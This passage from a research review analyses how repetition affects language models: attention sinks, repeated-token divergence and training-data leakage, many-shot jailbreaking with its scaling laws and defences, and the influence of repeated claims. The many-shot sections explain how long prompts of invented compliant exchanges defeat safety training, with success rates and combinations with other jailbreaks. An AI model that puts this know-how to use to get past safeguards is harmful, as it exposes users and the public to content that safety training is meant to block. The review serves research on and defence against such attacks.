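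The first step of the process also varies between models. Yona and colleagues report that the behaviour of the first attention layer was unique to LLaMA-2, although the other models had sink neurons too. Even in LLaMA-2, that layer cannot be the whole explanation. Kiya and colleagues found that making a token attend only to itself had very little effect in Llama-2-7B when they did it in only the first layer, but doing it in the first three layers produced at least 90% of the full effect in every model. The second or third attention layer must therefore help to preserve the mark, or mixing there would erase it. A long run of one token would still meet this condition, because its values are nearly identical in all these layers.

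Pythia's behaviour is harder to explain by the sink mechanism. Pythia 1.4B diverged in most of the runs by Nasr and colleagues, yet the smaller Pythia-1B showed almost no sink in the repetitive texts of Kiya and colleagues. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the models and tests differed, but they suggest that some models may diverge for other reasons, such as dilution of the instruction.

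The explanation also does not account for the leaked training data that made repeated-token divergence a privacy problem. If the model processes the latest token as the start of a text, it makes sense that it begins a new document, but this does not explain why the document should be memorised or why ChatGPT leaked so much more than other models. Yona and colleagues say the connection between sinks and leakage remains unclear. Their main example comes from Pythia-12B, which produced a passage about 3D printing after 50 copies of a short word. The passage resembles a website in the model's training data but does not match it word for word, so it would not count as memorised under the 50-token rule that Nasr and colleagues used.

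The theorem fits repeated pairs of tokens least well. If tokens A and B alternate, the attention output approaches a mixture of their two values, which differs from what either token would produce alone. Barbero and colleagues also show that alternation can prevent representational collapse. They compared the scores 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on with 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and the two sets of attention weights stayed clearly different however long the sequences became.

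This agrees with Nasr and colleagues' finding that models could usually repeat words of two or three tokens without diverging. It does not explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 diverged when Breitenbach and Wood gave them prompts containing repeated pairs of tokens. Dilution works with any tokens, so it could explain why the models lost track of their instructions, but not why they began to reproduce other documents. If the two tokens in a pair had very similar values, their mixture would be close to both and might still activate the sink neurons. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this, because the company has not released the models' parameters.

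The theorem applies even less to a repeated statement, which a separate theorem from 2026 covers, or to a long series of different examples. These prompts contain many different values, so the average does not approach the value of any single token. They can still change a model's behaviour, but through their content.

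## From 2024: many examples of one behaviour can outweigh safety training

In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with requests it should refuse, then adds a real request. A few of these exchanges rarely make a difference, but with hundreds of them the model tends to continue the pattern and answer the real request.

The attack became practical as context windows (the amount of text a model can process at once) grew. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a typical window held about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, the length of a long essay, and some held a million or more a year later. Anthropic warned other developers and added defences to its own systems before it published the attack on 2 April 2024.

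### How the number of examples matters

In the full paper, also called *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. They ran most experiments on Claude 2.0, with up to 256 examples in a prompt. The table shows how often Claude 2.0 gave a harmful reply to four types of harmful request.

| Examples in the prompt | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
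|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The longest of these prompts had nearly 70,000 tokens, and the rates were still rising at that length. A test with only a few examples would have missed the problem almost entirely.

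Milder misbehaviour took fewer examples. Claude 2.0 insulted users in more than half of its replies after about eight examples of an insulting assistant. With enough examples in the prompt, all five models gave the undesirable answer nearly every time to yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy.

Some members of the team repeated the work with separate code on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. With 128 examples, Claude 2.0 complied with 31% of the requests. The best earlier result against it on that benchmark was 2%.

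The basic attack needs a programming interface that accepts an invented conversation history. Anil and colleagues note that consumer services such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not offer this.

### The power law

The researchers also measured the negative log-likelihood of specific harmful replies, which reveals changes in probability too small to detect by counting harmful replies in a sample. If the probability of a reply rises from one in a billion to one in a million, a few hundred samples will almost certainly not include it, but its negative log-likelihood falls from 20.7 to 13.8.

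This measure, called the loss below, followed a power law:

```
loss(n) = C / n^α + K
```

Here *n* is the number of examples, *C* sets the height of the curve, α sets how quickly it falls, and *K* is the lower limit that the loss approaches. If *K* is zero, the formula becomes log(loss) = log(C) − α·log(n). This is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, where *C* sets the starting point and α sets the steepness.

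Suppose *C* is 4, α is 0.5 and *K* is zero, so the loss is 4/√n. The loss falls to 1 after 16 examples, which corresponds to a probability of about 37% for the harmful reply. If safety training doubles *C* to 8, reaching the same loss takes 64 examples. The table shows how the number of examples changes with other values.

| Starting point (C) | Slope (α) | Examples needed for a loss of 1 |
|---|---|---|
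| 4 | 0.5 | 16 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 64 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 256 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 256 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1,048,576 |
| 4 | 0 | never |

A higher starting point therefore means the attack needs more examples, but doesn't stop it. The attack would fail at any length if the slope were flat or the floor were high enough.

### Safety training raises the starting point

Anil and colleagues followed the curve while a model went through two common kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good replies. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own replies and the training process rewards the better ones. Both raised the starting point, so the model became less likely to comply when the prompt contained no examples, but neither reduced the slope. (One figure caption describes the starting point as falling, but the text describes a rise, which is what a lower chance of harm implies.)

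The researchers then fine-tuned a model to give harmless replies to prompts with up to ten bad examples, and tested it with up to 30. This again lowered the initial chance of a harmful reply, but hardly changed how quickly that chance grew with more examples. Reinforcement learning on a smaller version of Claude 2.0 gave a similar result. Anthropic concluded that such training "merely delayed the jailbreak".

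A delay may be enough if it makes the attack too long for the context window. Anil and colleagues accept this for models with a limited window, but warn that attackers can combine many-shot prompts with other jailbreaks. One such combination worked better than the many-shot prompt alone at every length tested.

### A link to ordinary learning from examples

Useful learning from examples follows the same kind of curve. The researchers gave the base model behind Claude 2.0 examples from six ordinary tests, including trivia and common-sense questions, and the loss on correct answers again fell as a power law. If the same mechanism produces both curves, a defence that stops a model learning from bad examples may also stop it learning from good ones.

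One possible explanation for the power law comes from a simplified model in which one attention head averages information from the end of each example. As the number of examples, n, grows, the random differences between them cancel out, and the gap between the expected success rate and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

Diluting attention to the beginning-of-sequence token can have a similar effect, because its attention weight also shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n as examples accumulate. But the simplified model predicts a fixed exponent of 1 in most cases, while the measured slopes varied between language models. The researchers left tests of these mechanisms to later work.

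### Larger models often learn faster

Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had steeper slopes and needed fewer examples to reach the same probability of a harmful reply. This is worrying because larger models also tend to have more dangerous knowledge.

The pattern does not hold for every task. In an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, Anil and colleagues found that size did not affect the exponent on tests of truthfulness or school mathematics. The larger models had a lower loss at every number of examples. Results on the psychopathy questions did not follow this rule.

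### Examples as evidence

The whole effect may arise because the model treats examples as evidence about what kind of text it is continuing. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief from new evidence.

Suppose there are only two possibilities: the assistant in the text either refuses harmful requests or complies with them. Each example of compliance multiplies the odds of the second possibility by a fixed factor:

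```
odds after n examples = starting odds × (p₊ / p₋)^n
```

Here p₊ is the probability that a compliant assistant would produce the example, and p₋ is the probability that a refusing one would. Suppose safety training has made the odds a million to one against compliance, and each example is three times as likely to come from a compliant assistant. The numbers are then as follows.

| Examples | Odds of a compliant assistant | Probability |
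|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 to 1 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 0.059 to 1 | 5.6% |
| 12 | 0.53 to 1 | 34.7% |
| 13 | 1.59 to 1 | 61.5% |
| 14 | 4.78 to 1 | 82.7% |
| 16 | 43.0 to 1 | 97.7% |

Thirteen examples are enough to overcome the million-to-one odds. If further training made the starting odds a billion to one against, the attacker would need only six more. Training that made each example weaker evidence would help far more. If each example multiplied the odds by 1.1 instead of 3, the attacker would need 145 examples to overcome the original odds, and if the factor were 1, the examples would have no effect.

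Arora and colleagues predict the probability of the next example by averaging over the two possibilities, weighting each by its updated probability. They also multiply *n* by a fitted number, because some examples are more informative than others.

Arora and colleagues fitted this formula to the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The trained version had lower starting probabilities for harmful behaviour, but enough examples still brought the behaviour back. They conclude that the training changed the model's starting probabilities but not its ability to behave harmfully. This agrees with Anil and colleagues' result, though it is based on two versions of one fairly small model.

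More training might work better. In small models built for the study, fine-tuning on one favoured type of text eventually moved almost all the starting probability to that type, but larger models needed more fine-tuning. Arora and colleagues suggest that real models may receive too little safety training, compared with pretraining, to change more than their starting probabilities.

The Bayesian formula's fit does not prove that models reason this way, because three formulas without a Bayesian basis fit about as well. Across seven models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the Bayesian formula had an average error of 0.163, and the other three had errors of 0.160 to 0.168. The Bayesian formula was better at predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%, but that test used only the small purpose-built models. Arora and colleagues say they have not shown that language models are Bayesian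 learners.

### Why the change can be sudden

Real models need far more than 13 examples to comply with most harmful requests. This may be partly because each new example counts for less than the one before. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) uses a Bayesian model in which evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples.

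If the evidence in the example above grew with the square root of *n*, overturning odds of a million to one would take 159 examples instead of 13, and odds of a billion to one would take 356 instead of 19. These larger figures are also invented, but they are much closer to the prompt lengths in the Claude 2.0 tests.

Bigelow and colleagues tested their model on five sets of questions about undesirable personalities and beliefs, with up to 128 examples. The behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changed slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off. The researchers also used activation steering, which adds a vector associated with the target personality to the hidden states. This made the rapid change happen after fewer or more examples, as changing the starting odds would.

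The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities at steering strengths that the team had not used to fit it. This is strong evidence that the formula describes these tests well. But the answers were all "yes" or "no", so it is less certain that the formula works equally well for long, detailed replies to dangerous requests.

A sudden change also makes safety testing harder. A model may seem safe with 50 examples and fail with 100, even though nothing unusual happens in between.

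### Examples as a form of training

Another explanation is that examples in a prompt act like training data. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that many-shot jailbreaking has nearly the same effect as briefly fine-tuning the model on the harmful examples, although the prompt does not change the model's parameters.

A very simple model shows how this is possible. It has a list of parameters *w* that all start at zero, and predicts *w · x* for an input *x*. One training step on *n* examples, each with an input xᵢ and a target yᵢ, gives:

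```
new parameters:   w = η·(y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + yₙxₙ)
prediction:       w · x = η·[y₁(x₁ · x) + y₂(x₂ · x) + … + yₙ(xₙ · x)]
```

η is the size of the training step. The second line has the same form as attention without the softmax, with *x* as the query, the example inputs as keys and the targets as values. An attention step can therefore make the same prediction as a trained model without changing any parameters. If η is 0.1 and every example has the input (1, 0) and the target 1, the prediction for (1, 0) is 0.1 after one example and 1 after ten.

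Chen and colleagues extend this reasoning to full transformers, where it holds only approximately. Each token in the prompt acts like a small change to the feed-forward network's parameters, and together these changes shift the hidden state of the final request. If the shift is small, it points roughly in the direction that training on the examples would produce.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the final hidden state of a harmful request moved further from the region typical of harmful requests, and towards the region typical of harmless ones, each time the number of bad examples before it increased from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16.

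This movement would fit the Bayesian account too, since a model that gradually changed its belief about the assistant should have gradually changing hidden states. Chen and colleagues' equation for the shift also does not explain why longer attacks work better. It divides by the number of examples, so the shift does not grow with that number unless the step size grows too.

In the Bayesian account, the examples select a behaviour that the model has already learned, whereas in the training account they push its behaviour in a new direction. One way to distinguish the accounts is to change the order of the examples, which makes no difference in the simplest Bayesian model but can matter when a model makes one training step after another.

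### How much of this is repetition

Many-shot jailbreaking cannot be simple copying, because the model has to write a new answer to a new request. In the personality tests of Bigelow and colleagues, for example, the undesirable answer was "yes" for half of the questions and "no" for the other half, so repeating either word would have matched the pattern only half of the time. Induction heads that match similar tokens rather than identical ones may contribute, but Anil and colleagues did not test this.

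Varied examples help when the final request is about something new. Anil and colleagues asked Claude 2.0 for help with deception after showing it examples on other topics. Examples about discrimination alone did not work, but a mixture of every topic except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. For most other topics, a mixture without the requested topic was less effective than examples on that topic, but it still became more effective as it got longer.

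In the HarmBench test, the attack also succeeded more often when all the examples came from the same category as the request, especially when there were few examples. HarmBench has too few requests in each category to fill a long prompt, so some appeared more than once, but this repetition evidently did not cancel out the benefit of matching the category.

There is also evidence that the examples don't need to vary. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. On the Llama models, one example repeated throughout the prompt worked better than hundreds of different ones, and even harmless examples worked. The length of the prompt mattered more than the number of examples in it.

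However, these prompts also contained an instruction to misbehave, and the models mostly resisted when Kim and colleagues replaced it with a harmless one. The results suggest that long prompts can make a model more likely to follow a bad instruction, which is different from learning bad behaviour from examples. One possible reason is that safety training uses mostly short conversations, but they did not test this.

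The Bayesian formula does not show whether exact copies work as well as different examples either, because Arora and colleagues assume identical examples to keep the mathematics simple and count every copy as new evidence. A careful reader would learn little from a repeated example but more from a different one, which would show that the first was not a one-off. Many-shot jailbreaking is therefore best understood as repeating a behaviour, and repeating the exact text is at most one way to do that.

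### Screening and changing the prompt

A classifier can often recognise a many-shot prompt because the prompt contains so much openly harmful text. In *Rapid Response* (2024), a classifier that checked incoming prompts reduced the success rate of the plain attack to zero, but the researchers also found a way past it.

Anil and colleagues instead added text to the prompt. In one version, they put 20 refusals of harmful requests in front of the attack. This lowered the attack's success rate only from 61% to 54%, perhaps because the attack itself contained 205 examples. In another, they put a warning before the attack and a short reminder after it, and the success rate fell to 2%.

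The main text gives these figures for requests about deception, but the appendix describes a mixture of all four types. The figures more likely come from the mixture, because the undefended rate at that length was 73% for deception and averaged 59% across the four types.

The warning worked at every length tested, but Anil and colleagues did not measure whether it made the model less useful, for example by causing it to refuse harmless requests. In its post, Anthropic also reported the fall from 61% to 2% and said it was still studying how such defences affect usefulness.

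### Training that did change the slope

In April 2025, Ackerman and Panickssery reported in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* that fine-tuning could flatten the slope after all. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 conversations. Some contained many bad examples followed by a proper refusal or a polite answer. Others were ordinary conversations or number puzzles, included to preserve the model's normal abilities.

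They combined this with input cleaning, which removes the special markers that separate a user's turns from the assistant's. An attacker can then only imitate those markers in ordinary text. Half of the attacks in the training data contained such imitations.

The table shows the share of inappropriate replies at the largest number of examples tested, which was 28 for the third set of harmful requests and 48 for the rest. Each figure is the average from two AI judges.

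| Test | No defence | Input cleaning | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 45% | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 21.5% | 0% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Insults | 96.5% | 63.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Fine-tuning removed the downward slope in three of the four tests, so adding bad examples no longer made a bad reply more likely. On the first set of harmful requests, it at least halved the slope but did not remove it. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the attack would start to work there at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens.

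They say this is about four times the model's context window, which they give as 8,192 tokens. But Kim and colleagues used models from the same Llama 3.1 family with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so an attack of that length would fit. The estimate is uncertain because it extends a curve measured only up to 48 examples.

The model kept most of its usefulness. It refused fewer harmless requests than before and learned equally well from harmless examples. Its score on a conversation test fell from 7.85 to 7.73, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the judges preferred the original model's replies in long, ordinary conversations, by 53% to about 20% on one set, with the rest undecided. The researchers think more varied training conversations would solve this.

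Ackerman and Panickssery believe their training succeeded where earlier attempts failed because it included attacks with imitation markers. They suspect that input cleaning worked well partly because a model this small is poor at interpreting unfamiliar markers. Anil and colleagues had found that changing the labels in the dialogue shifted the curve's starting point but not its slope.

The number of examples in each training prompt could also explain the different results. Anil and colleagues trained on prompts with up to ten examples and tested on up to 30, well beyond the training range. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 examples of harmful replies and 65 of insults, but tested on no more than 48. Similarly, when Xu and colleagues trained a model not to repeat sentences, training on short passages stopped working as the repetition continued. A test with several hundred examples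 would show whether the flatter slope lasts.

### One refusal at the end

In May 2026, Chen and colleagues proposed a defence called SafeEnd. It ends every prompt with one fixed example of an assistant refusing a harmful request, and the model needs no further training. The table shows the success rate of many-shot attacks on HarmBench and scores on a knowledge test (MMLU-Pro) and a long-text test (LongBench v2).

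| Model | Attack success, before → after | Knowledge test, before → after | Long-text test, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.5% → 4.2% | 44.3 → 44.0 | 27.0 → 26.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.5% → 3.5% | 56.7 → 56.5 | 30.0 → 29.8 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% → 4.5% | 86.2 → 86.0 | 54.2 → 53.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% → 4.2% | 85.5 → 85.3 | 63.3 → 62.6 |

The defence raised Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests only slightly, from 9.0% to 9.2% on XSTest. The training method MUSE lowered the attack success rate on the same model by less, to 25.0%, and raised unnecessary refusals to 28.0%. Chen and colleagues do not report whether MUSE changed the slope.

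They do not report a slope for SafeEnd either, but its protection held as attacks grew from 32 to 256 examples, with Llama's failure rate never exceeding 4.2%. This is encouraging, although a success rate can hide gradual changes that would show up in the negative log-likelihood.

The refusal's effect depended heavily on its position. A refusal at the start of the prompt lowered the success rate on Llama only to 58.0%, and one in the middle lowered it to 42.5%. This sensitivity to position does not fit a simple Bayesian model in which each example counts equally wherever it appears. It may also explain why 20 refusals at the start of a prompt had so little effect on Claude 2.0.

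In a model with a causal mask, later tokens cannot change the hidden states of earlier ones. The added example therefore can't literally move the hidden state of the harmful request back to the region where the model refuses, as Chen and colleagues say it does. The example must instead affect the positions after it, where the model begins its reply. It may work because the last thing in the prompt is then a refusal.

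The reported attack lengths are also inconsistent. The main results supposedly come from attacks with 32 examples, but elsewhere Chen and colleagues give 63.5% as Llama's rate with 64 examples, and say that Qwen's rose from 22.0% to 39.5% between 32 and 256 examples. The main results may therefore show the highest rate at any length. The defence reduces harm substantially either way, but the figures do not reliably show how models respond to 32 examples.

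### Results on newer models

Newer models appear to resist many-shot attacks better than Claude 2.0 did. Even without SafeEnd, attacks with 256 examples succeeded only 10.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3. The comparison is rough because the studies used different requests and ways of judging replies. The success rate still rose with the number of examples, so the newer models still had the underlying tendency.

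Resistance to this attack is also weak evidence of resistance to others. About 10% of many-shot attacks worked on GPT-4o, but a method that gradually steers a conversation towards harm worked every time on one set of requests. All these models date from 2024 or 2025, so their results cannot show how well the leading models of late 2026 would resist such attacks.

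## 2025 and 2026: what repeating the same statement or prompt does

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 repeated the same words, ranging from a whole prompt written twice to a single claim written a thousand times. The first copies often had a large effect, but later copies did not reliably add to it. Many-shot jailbreaking does get stronger as the prompt gets longer, but its examples mostly differ from one another.

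### Giving the whole prompt twice

The most useful kind of repetition is including the whole prompt twice, with no attempt to persuade the model of anything. In December 2025, Leviathan and colleagues reported testing this on seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, using seven benchmarks. They ran three of the benchmarks, which were multiple-choice, both with the question before the answer options and with it after them. This made 70 comparisons across all the models and benchmarks.

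When the models were told not to reason before answering, the doubled prompt won 47 of 70 comparisons and lost none. A difference counted as a win or a loss if its p-value was below 0.1. That is a lenient threshold, but chance alone would produce only about seven such differences, and roughly half would be losses.

The largest gain highlighted in the paper came from a simple lookup task, in which the prompt listed 50 names and then asked for the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite got 21.33% of these right with one copy of the prompt and 97.33% with two, a gain the causal mask can explain.

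1. The model processes the first list without access to the question, which comes later.
2. The first copy of the question can draw on every name, but the hidden states of those names contain nothing specific to the question.
3. In the second list, each name can draw on the first copy of the question, so its hidden state can reflect whether it is the one the question asks for.
4. The second copy of the question can then draw on these more useful hidden states.

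Leviathan and colleagues did not look inside the models to confirm this, but their results fit it. The gains on multiple-choice tests were larger when the options came before the question, which is when the mask hides the most.

A third copy often improved results much further on the name task and on a similar one, finding the name between two others in a list. It made little difference on most other tests. The mask alone does not explain the extra gain, because two copies already let every word draw on every other word. The third copy may help because it can draw on a second copy that the model has processed with the whole prompt available.

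The advantage mostly disappeared when the models reasoned step by step. The doubled prompt did better in five of 28 comparisons, worse in one and tied in 22. Leviathan and colleagues expected this, because models often begin their reasoning by restating the prompt, which already gives them a second copy. The technique is therefore less useful for the many newer models that reason by default.

Repeating a whole prompt helps a model use the information it already has without favouring any answer, whereas repeating a claim gives one answer more space in the prompt than the others.

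### One extra copy of a claim

A single extra copy can change which of two sources a model follows. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 instruction-trained models two tables about a fictional person, building or event. Each table named an invented source, and the two tables disagreed on one fact, such as a date of birth. The models had to choose between the two versions, and the researchers measured how much the sources changed the probability of each answer.

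The 13 models generally preferred information from a government agency to information from a social media user. When the user's table appeared twice, all 13 preferred the user's version. The researchers compared three ways of strengthening the weaker source.

| Change to the social media side | Average shift in preference |
|---|---|
| Same table twice, from the same user | 30.0 points |
| Same table twice, from two different users | 33.9 points |
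| One table, with both users named above it | 6.2 points |

Repetition gives some evidence that a statement is true only when it comes from a second, independent user. The models responded far more to the repeated text than to whether it came from a different user.

Models can still take evidence into account. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models followed a false claim more often when the prompt gave its source a better record of accuracy. Repetition seems to have its own effect, in addition to any weight a model gives to the source.

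Schuster and colleagues also tried instructing the models to consider how credible the sources were and not to be swayed by repetition. This weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original preference. Fine-tuning worked better. They trained Gemma-3-4B to answer prompts containing a duplicate table the way the original model answered them without the duplicate. Together, this training and an instruction to consider the sources cut the effect of a repeated table from 33.2 points to 7.2 in conflicts between a government agency and a social media user.

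Repetition does not affect every model in this way. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) tested four small models for a bias that psychologists have long observed in people, who tend to rate a claim as truer if they have seen it before. Each model played a social media user reading five news feeds, all of which contained the same statement. The models then rated that statement and three new ones on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher the repeated statements scored than the new ones.

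| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Only Gemma's ratings closely resembled people's, with repetition clearly raising its truth ratings, and by more than its other ratings. Qwen rated repeated statements higher on everything, especially importance, so it may have favoured familiar text in general. Repetition did not measurably change GPT-5-nano's truth ratings, and slightly lowered its ratings of how interesting the statements were.

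Both studies compared repeated text with text that appeared once or not at all. Neither varied the number of copies, so they do not show whether a hundred copies would affect a model more than two would.

### A thousand copies of an asserted answer

Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, tested the effect of repeating a statement up to 1,000 times. Their prompts contained a question, repeated copies of a short statement that a particular answer was true, and a final cue to answer. For example, a prompt might contain a question about the capital of Australia, followed by many copies of a statement that it is Sydney. They tested six models with about 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and their three main question sets contained 2,330 questions.

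The responses varied widely. Some answers changed after very few copies and others only after many. Some never changed at all.

To explain this, they proved a theorem about a prompt made up of a fixed question, *N* copies of a fixed statement and a fixed ending. As *N* grows, the hidden state of the last token approaches a fixed vector in each layer. The proof goes through the model one layer at a time.

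1. With rotary position encoding, the score between two tokens rises and falls with their distance, as a sum of a fixed number of waves. Averages over many evenly spaced copies therefore settle down. For example, the average of the repeating sequence 1, 0, −1, 0 is 0.2 after five terms and 0.01 after 101.
2. In the first layer, each head's output at the last token is a ratio of two such averages, so it settles down as well.
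3. The same is true inside the repeated text. The first word of the 900th copy ends up with nearly the same hidden state as the first word of the 901st.
4. The next layer therefore also receives a long run of nearly identical copies, and the argument applies again.

The theorem assumes an unlimited context window, bounded hidden states, and no position information other than rotary encoding. It resembles the theorem by Yona and colleagues about a single repeated token, except that a repeated statement does not come to look like the start of a text.

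Because the last hidden state settles down, so does the model's preference between two answers. Hu and colleagues measure this preference with the logit gap:

```
gap = (w_a − w_b) · h
```

Here *h* is the final hidden state, w_a is the output vector for the asserted answer and w_b is the output vector for the model's original answer. If the gap is positive, the asserted answer is more probable. If it is −1, the original answer is about 2.7 times as probable as the asserted one. If the gap approaches a negative limit as the statement is repeated, the original answer remains more probable however many repetitions are added, but if the limit is positive, the asserted answer eventually becomes more probable.

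Hu and colleagues conclude that repeated statements do not act as accumulating evidence, but the theorem does not show that a model treats a repeated claim differently from new evidence. It shows that the gap cannot grow forever, as it would if a model counted every copy as new evidence, as in the simplest Bayesian formula for many-shot jailbreaking. However, the assumption that hidden states are bounded already limits the gap for any prompt, including one full of real and independent evidence.

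### What happens to the question

Hu and colleagues describe the limit as dependent on the question, which would explain why some answers resist repetition. This is hard to reconcile with their proof. A key step is dilution, in which the copies take attention weight from the question, as they do from an instruction, until the question's share shrinks to zero.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how quickly this could happen. Suppose the question has 20 tokens and the statement has five. The columns show the question's share of the attention weight when its tokens score the same as the statement's, 3 higher, and 6 higher.

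| Copies of the statement | Same score | 3 higher | 6 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 28.6% | 88.9% | 99.4% |
| 100 | 3.8% | 44.5% | 94.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 7.4% | 61.7% |

Every column eventually falls to zero. The question could also influence later tokens indirectly, through the early copies of the statement that draw on it, but further repetition dilutes those copies in every layer, just as it does when a single token repeats. In the limit, the final hidden state depends only on the repeated statement and the ending of the prompt.

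The limiting gap can then vary between questions for only two reasons. The repeated statement differs, because the researchers chose a different false answer for each question. The gap is also measured between the asserted answer and the model's original answer, which depends on the question.

Neither of these means that the model retains what it learned in training. Suppose two prompts ask for the capitals of Australia and Canada respectively, and both continue with endless copies of the same statement about Sydney. The final hidden states would approach the same vector, so the model would give both questions the same answer. If that answer were "Canberra", the model would seem to resist the repetition in the first case, but it would also give "Canberra" as the capital of Canada.

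Real prompts are finite, and the table shows that 1,000 copies may be far from the limit. In the last column, the question still has most of the weight. Its share drops only from 64.2% to 61.7% over the last 100 copies, so slowly that it could seem to have settled.

With the same numbers, an answer could change only after many copies. Suppose the gap starts at −2 and moves towards a limit of 3 in proportion to the weight the question has lost. In the middle column, the gap would be −1.4 after ten copies and 0.8 after 100, and the answer would change at the 54th copy. If the gap started at −6 and had a limit of −1, the answer would never change.

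### What the finite tests measured

Hu and colleagues first checked whether the models' internal preferences had stopped changing by 1,000 copies. Depending on the model and the questions, 87% to 100% of layers had settled when the limit on remaining variation was 10%, and 34% to 95% when it was 1%. The preferences were clearly changing more slowly by then, but the slow decline in the last column above would also produce results like these.

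They then estimated the limiting gap and used its sign to predict whether the model would change its answer. The table shows the average accuracy across the six models.

| Type of change | 500 copies | 750 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong answer to another | 85.5% | 85.7% | 86.1% |
| Right answer to a wrong one | 82.6% | 80.4% | 80.0% |
| Wrong answer to the right one | 80.8% | 79.9% | 82.2% |

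These figures are weaker evidence about endless repetition than they seem. For each estimate, the researchers start with the hidden states from a real run with, for example, 1,000 copies. They sample from the copies to estimate their combined effect, treating every copy as identical to the last one, and then add the question's full contribution. They compare the result with the model's answer at the same number of copies. This tests whether the copies have become nearly interchangeable, as the theorem predicts, but it doesn't test the limit itself, where the question's contribution would be zero.

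It is also unclear how well the method identifies answers that repetition will not change. Hu and colleagues report both accuracy and F1 scores, which do not count correct negative predictions. In five of the six models, the two scores together imply that the great majority of correct predictions were positive, apparently meaning that the answer would change. Always predicting a change would have done about as well or better in most of these tests. If this reading is right, repetition changed at least two-thirds of the answers tested in those five models.

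Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest model, was the exception. Its scores imply that, when the asserted answer was correct, at most 41% of answers had changed after 750 copies, but at least 87% had changed after 1,000. Either its behaviour was still changing sharply with more copies, or the two tests used different questions.

The theorem correctly describes where the process ends, and the experiments show that some answers stay the same even after hundreds of copies. The reason is still uncertain. The question may have kept enough attention weight to preserve those answers, in which case a longer prompt could still change them.

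### When more copies make a word less likely

In Wang's experiments, a repeated word's probability often rose and then fell, instead of settling, as the number of copies increased to as many as 30. The main test used between 182 and 258 common nouns per model. It placed the opening of a new sentence after the copies and measured the probability that the repeated noun would come next.

The size of the fall is a fraction of the highest probability reached:

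```
drop = (highest probability − probability after 30 copies) / highest probability
```

A noun that peaks at 0.20 and ends at 0.08 has a drop of 0.6. Across the 13 models, the average drop ranged from 0.138 in SmolLM2-1.7B to 0.733 in Qwen2.5-14B, with no clear relation to model size. It was also positive in every test with Spanish, Chinese, German and French nouns.

However, the drop cannot be negative, because the highest probability is chosen from a set that includes the result after 30 copies. A curve that merely wobbled would also have a positive drop. A stricter test is whether the average curve peaked before 30 copies. With the main sentence opening, it did for 12 of the 13 models, all but SmolLM2-1.7B. The rise and fall is common but not universal, because across the five openings Wang used, at least 15 of the 65 average curves were still at their highest after 30 copies.

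To find the cause, Wang tested four models with other text in place of the 30 copies. The table shows the average probability of the original noun in the new sentence.

| Text before the new sentence | ModernBERT-large | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 copies of the noun | 0.260 | 0.062 | 0.109 | 0.042 |
| 3 copies of the noun | 0.294 | 0.121 | 0.124 | 0.027 |
| Nothing | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
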